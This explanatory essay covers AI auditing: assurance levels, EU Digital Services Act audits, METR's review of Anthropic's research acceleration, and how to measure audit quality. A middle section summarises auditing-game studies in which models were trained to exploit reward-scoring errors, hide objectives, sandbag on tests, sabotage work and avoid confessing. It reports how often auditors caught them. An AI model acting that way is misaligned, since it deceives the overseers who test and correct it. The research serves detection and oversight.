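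At Level 4, the auditor has to assume that the company will exploit any chance to cheat. She should be able to detect even fairly small hidden training runs. In an example from Brundage and colleagues, the auditor uses hardware checks and cryptographic logs to confirm that a company has kept to agreed limits on retraining a model for dangerous purposes. A completely new method of evasion could still get past her. Brundage and colleagues think governments may need this level to verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

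For now, they recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

### Why a level is not a safety rating

An assurance level describes the work behind a conclusion, so an auditor at level 3 could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor. Brundage and colleagues say this explicitly, but most of their examples are favourable because they expect companies to work with their auditors and fix many faults before the report comes out.

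Buyers could easily misread the level as a grade and assume that "level 3" is a better mark than "level 1". Suppose one developer has a level 1 report with no serious findings and a competitor has a level 3 report that lists ten faults. The competitor may well be safer, since an auditor with level 3 access to the first developer might have found twenty. A company that suspects it has problems also has a reason to buy a level 1 audit, which costs less and is less likely to uncover them. Auditors should therefore always print the level next to the verdict, and customers could ask why a rich company chose the lowest level.

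Deep access has already led to unfavourable conclusions. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that deals with AI systems doing AI research, and concluded that the report didn't adequately support its own conclusion. It objected, among other things, that Anthropic had relied on a survey about the use of its models whose sample size and framing made the results weak evidence about the overall level of risk. METR was judging the argument, and an auditor can be very confident that an argument for safety is weak without knowing whether the system is dangerous.

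### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The European Union already requires yearly audits that cover some AI systems. The Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining VLOP*, points out that this threshold measures size and does not imply wrongdoing. The duties include independent audits and rules on recommender systems, the software that decides which posts, videos or products each user sees. In August 2026 the European Commission designated the chatbot ChatGPT as a search engine subject to these duties, according to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*.

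The platform pays for the audit. The Commission's delegated regulation, which contains the detailed audit rules, requires the auditor to reach her conclusions with reasonable assurance. She gives a positive, positive with comments or negative conclusion on each duty separately. A platform could therefore get a positive conclusion for offering a feed that doesn't use personal profiles and a negative one for its protection of children.

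*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) examines the documents that platforms had published by the start of December. Pornhub had again refused to verify the age of all its users, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, so at least in this case an auditor was willing to contradict the client that paid it.

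An audit can give reasonable assurance about compliance without showing that users are safe. Scott and Jahangir note that the documents don't address whether the companies keep their users safe. TikTok, for example, reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026. It wasn't clear whether these were all the AI-generated videos on the platform, so an auditor could confirm the count with great confidence and still not know whether TikTok labels most such videos or only a few.

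### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Safety researchers worry that as AI research accelerates, systems that help build their successors could improve faster than people can test them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much research has accelerated at one company. METR had unusually deep access, but the assessment is heavily redacted.

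Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also said it would not be surprised if the true rate were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, so the interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and called this judgement substantially uncertain.

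METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the time of two and a half full-time people, and held about 15 interviews. METR called its access "unprecedented", as quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The access included data on how Anthropic trains its models, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models free of charge. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

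Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the material "could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table describing what it could not discuss, including estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better training methods instead of more computing power) and details of possible bottlenecks.

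The access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic described the speed-up that AI gave its research as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that Anthropic added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. Anthropic's public wording was consistent with its central estimate, but public readers couldn't tell how close to 2 that estimate was.

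METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### What a reader can rely on

Readers can treat the main conclusions as METR's own, because it was free to share its highest-level judgements about risk. They can also examine the benchmark analysis and see how much its result depends on METR's choices. They can't judge how strongly the redacted evidence supports the conclusions, and METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even people who saw everything were unsure what it meant.

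The assessment provides no assurance about how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, because Anthropic dropped METR's planned check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as accountants can, when a company refuses access without adequate justification. Under this rule, an auditor would ask Anthropic for its reason and count the refusal against the company if the reason was poor.

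METR also points out that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator that takes no money from a company can still depend on it for access. It would depend on the company less if the law guaranteed that access, as Illinois has done for the auditors of large developers.

Deep access doesn't make every question answerable either. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in September that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). She observes that companies don't make structured claims about risk that someone could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. She is right about loss of control, but auditors can already verify narrower claims, such as whether a company ran a test before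 a release.

### The projected dates and what has happened since

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that level 1 audits were already possible. They expected level 2 to be ready by early to mid-2026. They suggested early 2027 for level 3 and late 2027 for level 4, but only if large investments began soon.

METR's work at Anthropic comes closest to level 2. It began in August, slightly later than projected, and lasted almost three months, during which METR saw internal documents and interviewed staff. But METR mostly studied one question, while a level 2 audit would cover the company's safety practices more broadly. Level 2 also calls for work like the check on computing power that Anthropic dropped. METR did go further than level 2 requires by not taking payment from Anthropic, which is forbidden only from level 3.

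In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture. This may be the start of the long engagements that level 3 requires. Level 3 still looks some way off, however, because its auditors would also need the authority to examine any area of concern, which they lack if the company can cancel a check.

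### What the report has to disclose

Since real assessments rarely fit one level exactly, an auditor should describe her work as well as naming a level. Staufer and colleagues propose that every report include an audit card, a structured account of the context, which they based on 25 earlier papers. It covers six topics:

- who the auditors are, including their expertise and background
- what they evaluated, and when the result will be obsolete
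- how they did it, and how to interpret the scores
- what access, time, computing power and money they had
- how the company chose and paid them
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can report errors

For each topic, the auditor should also justify her choices and state her assumptions and limitations. For the CV tool, she might write that she tested the August version for three weeks without seeing the code, that the vendor chose and paid her, and that a colleague checked her calculations. She would add that her conclusion depends on the assumption that the invented CVs resemble real ones.

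The 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 that Staufer and colleagues scored were weak on assumptions as well as on access and payment. They averaged 0.56 out of 2 for assumptions, and eight didn't state any. Twelve gave some details of the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their background. Practice also varied within companies, with four Google DeepMind documents having overall averages between 0.56 and 1.44.

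METR's assessment discloses much of what those reports left out, including the dates, the staff time, the terms of payment and a conflict of interest. But disclosing these details doesn't show that the work was good. Under the scoring system Staufer and colleagues used, a report gets full marks for review if it states that nobody reviewed the evaluation and explains why.

Brundage and colleagues also propose that the auditor list what she excluded, why she excluded it, and any reservations about her conclusion. The reasons for exclusions matter because running out of time should affect readers' confidence differently than being refused access by the company.

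### When a conclusion expires

Even an accurate report can mislead someone who reads it after the system has changed. METR's conclusion about the models of 15 July came out on 5 November, nearly four months later. It was still useful for judging Anthropic's August report, but it provided no assurance about newer models.

The simplest way to limit how long an audit conclusion applies is to give it an end date, which is easy to understand but doesn't account for how fast the system changes. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic's models now make about as much progress on well-specified tasks during a one-year certificate as they would have made during a two-year certificate at the earlier pace.

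Brundage and colleagues also propose "live certification", in which a certificate is valid only while its assumptions hold. The certificate would specify the model version, the safety settings, how customers access the model, and which changes require a new review. After such a change, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until she had reviewed the change. Similarly, an aviation organisation that no longer meets the requirements after a change must seek an amendment to its approval.

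An audit conclusion needs to specify more than the model version, because a developer can change a system's behaviour without changing the model. The developer might give the model a new tool, loosen a filter, or send some users' requests to a different model. Staufer and colleagues therefore suggest that an evaluation can become obsolete when the system's components or context of use change, as well as after substantial further training.

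A certificate for the CV tool could cover the August version, warehouse applications and a cut-off at 70. It would lapse if the vendor rented a different language model, or if the retailer began using the tool for office jobs. The vendor might not hear about the office jobs, so the retailer would also have to report changes.

Companies have a reason not to report a change that would make them lose their certificate. Auditors can guard against this by monitoring the system themselves, continuously if it changes every day. Retesting at fixed intervals is cheaper, but with quarterly retests, which AIUC-1 requires, a fault could go unnoticed for almost three months.

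### How large a change has to be

Live certification depends on deciding which changes are material. Accountants have rules of thumb for materiality and often start from about 5% of a company's profit before tax. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no comparable consensus on how much an AI system has to change before it needs a new audit.

Suppose a later version of the CV tool has an average gap of 1 point and passes because the limit is 2. The auditor decides that the certificate will lapse if an update increases the gap by more than 0.5 points. Each of the next four updates adds 0.3 points, so the certificate remains valid even though the gap is now 2.2 points, above the limit. The auditor should therefore compare each update with the version she certified, not with the version just before it. The total increase would then pass 0.5 points at the second update, when the gap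 was 1.6 points and still within the limit.

Chance can also trigger a review. If the gaps in individual pairs have a standard deviation of 20 points and the auditor tests 500 new pairs for each version, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The measured gap would move by more than 0.5 points in either direction about 69% of the time, even if the tool hadn't changed. Customers would soon learn to ignore the warnings. To reduce these false alarms to 5%, the auditor would need about 12,300 pairs per version.

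She could use far fewer pairs by giving every version the same CVs, because much of the random variation between pairs would then cancel out. She should still add some new pairs each time, in case the vendor has adjusted the tool to the old ones.

How large a change must be to count as material also depends on how close the system is to its limit. If the limit is a gap of 2 points, an increase of 0.5 matters little for a tool with a gap of 0.2, but it makes a tool with a gap of 1.8 fail. The auditor could set the trigger as a share of the remaining margin, such as half. A tool certified at 1 point would then need a new review at 1.5, and one certified at 1.8 would need it at 1.9. Applying the rule so close to the limit would require very precise measurements, so it might be more sensible to certify that tool only until its next update.

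## Measuring whether audits find and fix problems

An up-to-date audit report on the CV tool can still miss a serious fault, and even a report that describes every fault correctly can change nothing if the vendor ignores it. Someone has to measure the audit itself to find out how often either happens.

| Measure | Data it needs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted flaws found | Systems with flaws that the organisers know about and the auditor doesn't | Planted flaws may be unlike real ones |
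| False-alarm rate | Systems known to be sound | A "sound" system may have flaws that nobody has noticed |
| Agreement between auditors | Separate audits of the same version | Auditors may share a blind spot |
| Share of findings remedied | A list of findings and a retest of each | The company may fix the trivial ones first |
| Recurrence | Retests of several later versions | A fault may return after the retests stop |
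| Harm after the audit | Records of harm before and after, for audited and unaudited systems | Harm may fall for other reasons, or go unreported |

The first two measures have to be read together, because an auditor who fails every system will find every flawed one. Suppose an auditor fails nine of ten flawed hiring tools and three of ten sound ones. If 5% of the tools on the market are flawed, then out of 1,000 tools she will fail 45 of the 50 flawed ones and 285 of the 950 sound ones. Only 14% of the tools she fails will be flawed.

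Auditors can have a high rate of agreement by chance alone. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes a pilot with a leading AI developer that would count as a success only if auditors agreed on at least 90% of their ratings. But if two auditors each pass 95% of topics at random, they will agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time. The pilot should therefore report a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. The pilot would count minor gaps as well as outright failures, which makes sense because a small pilot may turn up few failures.

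### Human auditors and hidden flaws

In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw in an AI model and another team looks for it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit errors in the software that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of four teams found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Those three could examine the model and its training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages. This suggests that access matters, but only one team had limited access, so the result could also reflect that team's skill or luck.

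*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game run by the British government's AI Security Institute. The auditors received five models, some of which hid their abilities during tests. After up to 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one model correctly, missed one that was hiding its abilities, and wrongly flagged all three benign ones. With up to 80 more hours and permission to retrain the models, they classified two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses. Taylor and colleagues warn that results from a single team and so few models can't establish a general detection rate.

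Auditors at Anthropic did much better against models that made no effort to hide their sabotage. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two benign ones. A researcher working with an automated auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. The chance of doing so by guessing is about 3%.

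The automated auditor's summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had produced about 2,100 transcripts, and its notes on individual transcripts nearly always identified the sabotage. But the overall summary didn't reflect these notes, and the average scores of two saboteurs looked much like those of the benign models. The researcher found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the worst scores.

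Human auditors can also struggle to find problems in research records. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at one threshold, human auditors flagged 51% of sabotaged records and 31% of honest ones.

### Automated auditors

A human team can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Expert auditors are also scarce. An AI agent can start each run with no memory of earlier ones, so researchers can compare tools over many runs.

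In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an agent solved the game from Marks and colleagues in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their first idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so the figures may be too high.

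AuditBench extends the method to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests. An agent based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 named the right behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model it was auditing. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. But a run counted as a success if any of up to ten guesses was correct. Every model also had a planted behaviour, so these figures don't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

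A later tool improved the result only slightly, if at all. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an add-on that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. With this add-on, the agent succeeded in 59% of runs, against 53% for the next best tool in their comparison. The lead is only about one percentage point over the 58.0% from AuditBench. On a copy of the model from Marks and colleagues, the add-on revealed 16 of 52 planted behaviours but never the objective behind them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that an agent with another tool, which translates a model's internal activity into words, did find the root cause without seeing the training data. The paper also reports advice to treat such translations as hypotheses and check them another way.

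In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) measured both the flaws an auditor detected and its false alarms. They trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare and made 24 copies with one flaw each, such as underestimating the risk for a group of patients. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times. It could only submit invented patients and see the predictions.

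GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The three runs on each of the 24 models always had the same result, so the effective sample size was only 24 and the 95% confidence interval is 80% to 99%. The one flaw it missed was the smallest of its kind. A simple program found all 24, but Liu and Yang wrote it knowing which kinds of flaw to look for. They also named these kinds in their instructions to GPT-6 Astra, so the test doesn't show how well it would find a kind of flaw it hadn't been told about.

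GPT-6 Astra also listed at least one problem in 21 of its 24 runs on the sound models. Across all the models, 60% of the problems that a program could check failed the check. Most of these were real but too small to count, and 15% of the checkable problems didn't appear in the model. When GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw, it nearly always listed that flaw first. This ordering doesn't help an auditor who doesn't know whether there is a flaw, because in 11 of the runs on sound models the first problem listed wasn't there. The auditor would have to check each report by querying the model again, which a program can do with little compute.

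| Exercise | Auditor | Flaws found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Four human teams, one model | Three of four teams succeeded | Not tested |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | One human team | 1 of 2 models | 3 of 3 models |
| Treutlein and colleagues | One researcher with an AI agent | 3 of 3 models | 0 of 2 models |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | AI agent | 58.0% of runs | Not tested |
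| Liu and Yang | AI model | 69 of 72 runs | At least one problem listed in 21 of 24 runs |

The rows don't form a ranking, since the flaws differed greatly in difficulty.

### Planted and natural flaws

Some planted flaws are probably easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small part of a model in ways researchers can often read, while a natural fault may be spread more widely. Organisers also tend to choose flaws they can describe in a sentence, so that they can mark the auditors' answers. The auditors know there is something to find, which may make them search harder than they would in a routine audit.

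Other planted flaws are harder to find because the organisers try to hide them from the auditors. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools ranged from 22.2% to 51.3%, depending on how the researchers had planted the behaviours and trained the models not to confess. Taylor and colleagues note that if a model developed such behaviour by itself, its written reasoning might reveal its strategy. Their models had learned the behaviour directly and could produce it without reasoning about it.

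Planting a flaw can also damage the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 small models with hidden decision rules and found that the original training had reduced their general chat quality to about 86% of the unmodified model's. They retrained the models with a less damaging method. One tool for reading a model's internal activity improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. A low detection rate may therefore be partly due to how the flaw was planted.

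Auditors can also estimate how many natural flaws they have missed, using a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose two auditors examine the CV tool separately. The first finds 12 flaws, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second auditor found half of the first one's flaws, so she probably found about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of 20. Together they found 16, so about 4 remain.

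This calculation assumes that the auditors work independently and that every fault is equally easy to find. If both auditors use the same AI agent, or if some faults are much harder to find than others, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

### Facial analysis before and after a public audit

The best-known evidence that a public audit can lead companies to fix flaws comes from Gender Shades, a 2018 study in which Buolamwini and Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ that predict a person's gender from a photograph. The products misclassified darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added products from Amazon and Kairos.

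| Company | Named in the first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

Verma and colleagues conclude that the audit led to fairer systems. The pattern supports this, since all three named companies improved within about a year, most of all for the group the audit had focused on. The companies that had not received attention were still doing badly.

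But the comparison can't show how much of the improvement the audit caused. Estimating that would mean subtracting the change at the unnamed companies from the change at the named ones, and there is no 2017 figure for Amazon, one of the unnamed companies. IBM's error rate fell by 17.7 percentage points. If Amazon's had fallen by 15 points over the same period, the audit would explain little of IBM's progress, but if it hadn't changed, the audit might explain nearly all of it.

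The auditors also did not choose the companies at random, and five are too few to average out the differences between them. The second test used the same photographs, so a company could have improved its score without improving as much on other faces. The unnamed companies could also read the first audit, and if it prompted them to improve, the comparison would understate the audit's effect.

### Findings that nobody acts on

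Birhane and colleagues conclude that only some audits lead to accountability, such as a redesigned product, a fine or a ban, so Gender Shades may be an exception. Their paper, *AI auditing*, covers 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022, along with the work of journalists, campaigners, governments, law firms, consultancies and companies.

Birhane and colleagues found that the effects of academic audits were often unclear. The word "accountability" appeared in only 14% of the abstracts about audits of products, models or algorithms, and few of these audits came with demands for specific changes. The results of commercial audits were also hard to trace. The researchers examined three consultancies, including Eticas and BABL AI, and could identify little impact beyond one firm's influence on policy.

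Some audits and campaigns had clear results. An academic audit led to the withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images, a widely used dataset. Foxglove, a non-profit law firm, helped end the use of an algorithm that graded British school-leavers and another that sorted visa applications. Academic audits tended to produce the most visible changes when they publicly named a company and attracted journalists, activists or regulators.

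This evidence shows that many audits have no documented effect, though some of them may have had effects that nobody documented. A consultancy's client may fix a fault under a confidentiality agreement, and academic work may take years to influence anyone. But Birhane and colleagues counted even media coverage as an impact, so some of the audits with a recorded impact may have changed very little. They also did not compare the audited systems with similar unaudited ones.

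If Diakopoulos is right that an audit only supplies information for others to use, this criticism expects too much of auditors. A journalist who proves the CV tool is biased can't order the retailer to stop using it, so it would be unfair to call her audit bad because the retailer kept it.

Still, auditors can make action more or less likely. Diakopoulos notes that a company has less room to dispute a rigorous audit. In interviews for *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), four practitioners said they needed to know what an audit had covered and whether they could repeat a successful attack after a fix. If an auditor reports only that "the tool leaks addresses", the vendor can't tell whether its fix worked. It would be fairest to judge auditors by how accurate and useful their findings are, and companies by the share of those findings they fix.

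### Who checks the auditors

Clients can rarely judge an auditor's work, so in finance a regulator does. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and smaller ones at least once every three years. Inspectors select some audits because they look risky and others at random. They read the working papers for the most difficult parts and question the audit team.

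PCAOB inspectors mainly check whether auditors had enough evidence for their opinions. In 2023, they found too little evidence in about 46% of the audits they reviewed. The accounts in those audits may still have been right, since an auditor can do too little work and reach the correct opinion. The 46% figure also overstates the problem in the average audit, because inspectors look for risky ones. The PCAOB publishes these deficiencies, but keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls confidential if the firm corrects them within a year.

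Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. They hope a private body would keep up with the technology better than a government agency. In the meantime, they want AI companies, investors, insurers and philanthropists to pay for public assessments of audit quality. Money from AI companies would need safeguards, because a company could otherwise favour assessors who approve of its auditor.

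An inspector of AI auditors could also give several firms copies of the CV tool, some with a planted flaw, and publish each firm's detection and false-alarm rates, which is difficult to do in finance. This would work only if the firms couldn't tell the copies from ordinary work, since otherwise they would take more care than usual. The test would be feasible for a small hiring tool but much harder for an audit of a whole company, which can't be copied.

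### A trial of an audit method

The randomised trial that Kim and colleagues suggest for their framework would suit other audit methods too. For hiring tools, researchers could audit a randomly chosen half of the companies at the start and the other half when the trial ends. Random assignment matters because companies that volunteer for audits may already be more careful than the rest.

A separate team would test every tool with new paired CVs before the audits and again a year or two later, without knowing which companies were audited. It would also count how many suitable applicants from each group got a call. The audit teams would need similar experience and equal time, so that the trial didn't merely compare good auditors with bad ones. Researchers should assign companies that rent the same tool to the same arm of the trial, because a correction for one would reach them all.

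Suppose half of the tools would fail the final test without an audit, and 30% would fail with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the trial needs (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.2² ≈ 90 companies in each group. If the audit reduced failures only to 40%, each group would need about 385 companies.

In an experiment by Park and colleagues, 71 people searched for failures in AI shopping assistants, with and without help from AI agents. With help, the average share of successful attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. But the participants often accepted the agents' judgements and draft reports with few changes, so the help may also have reduced their independent judgement. The experiment measured only the search for failures, not whether anyone fixed them. The Carnegie Mellon pilots had no comparison group.

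A trial of this size is impossible among developers of the most advanced models, because there are too few of them. Researchers could instead randomly assign audit teams to different models from the same developer, use planted flaws to measure what each team misses, and, after six months, retest the models for the real flaws the teams found.
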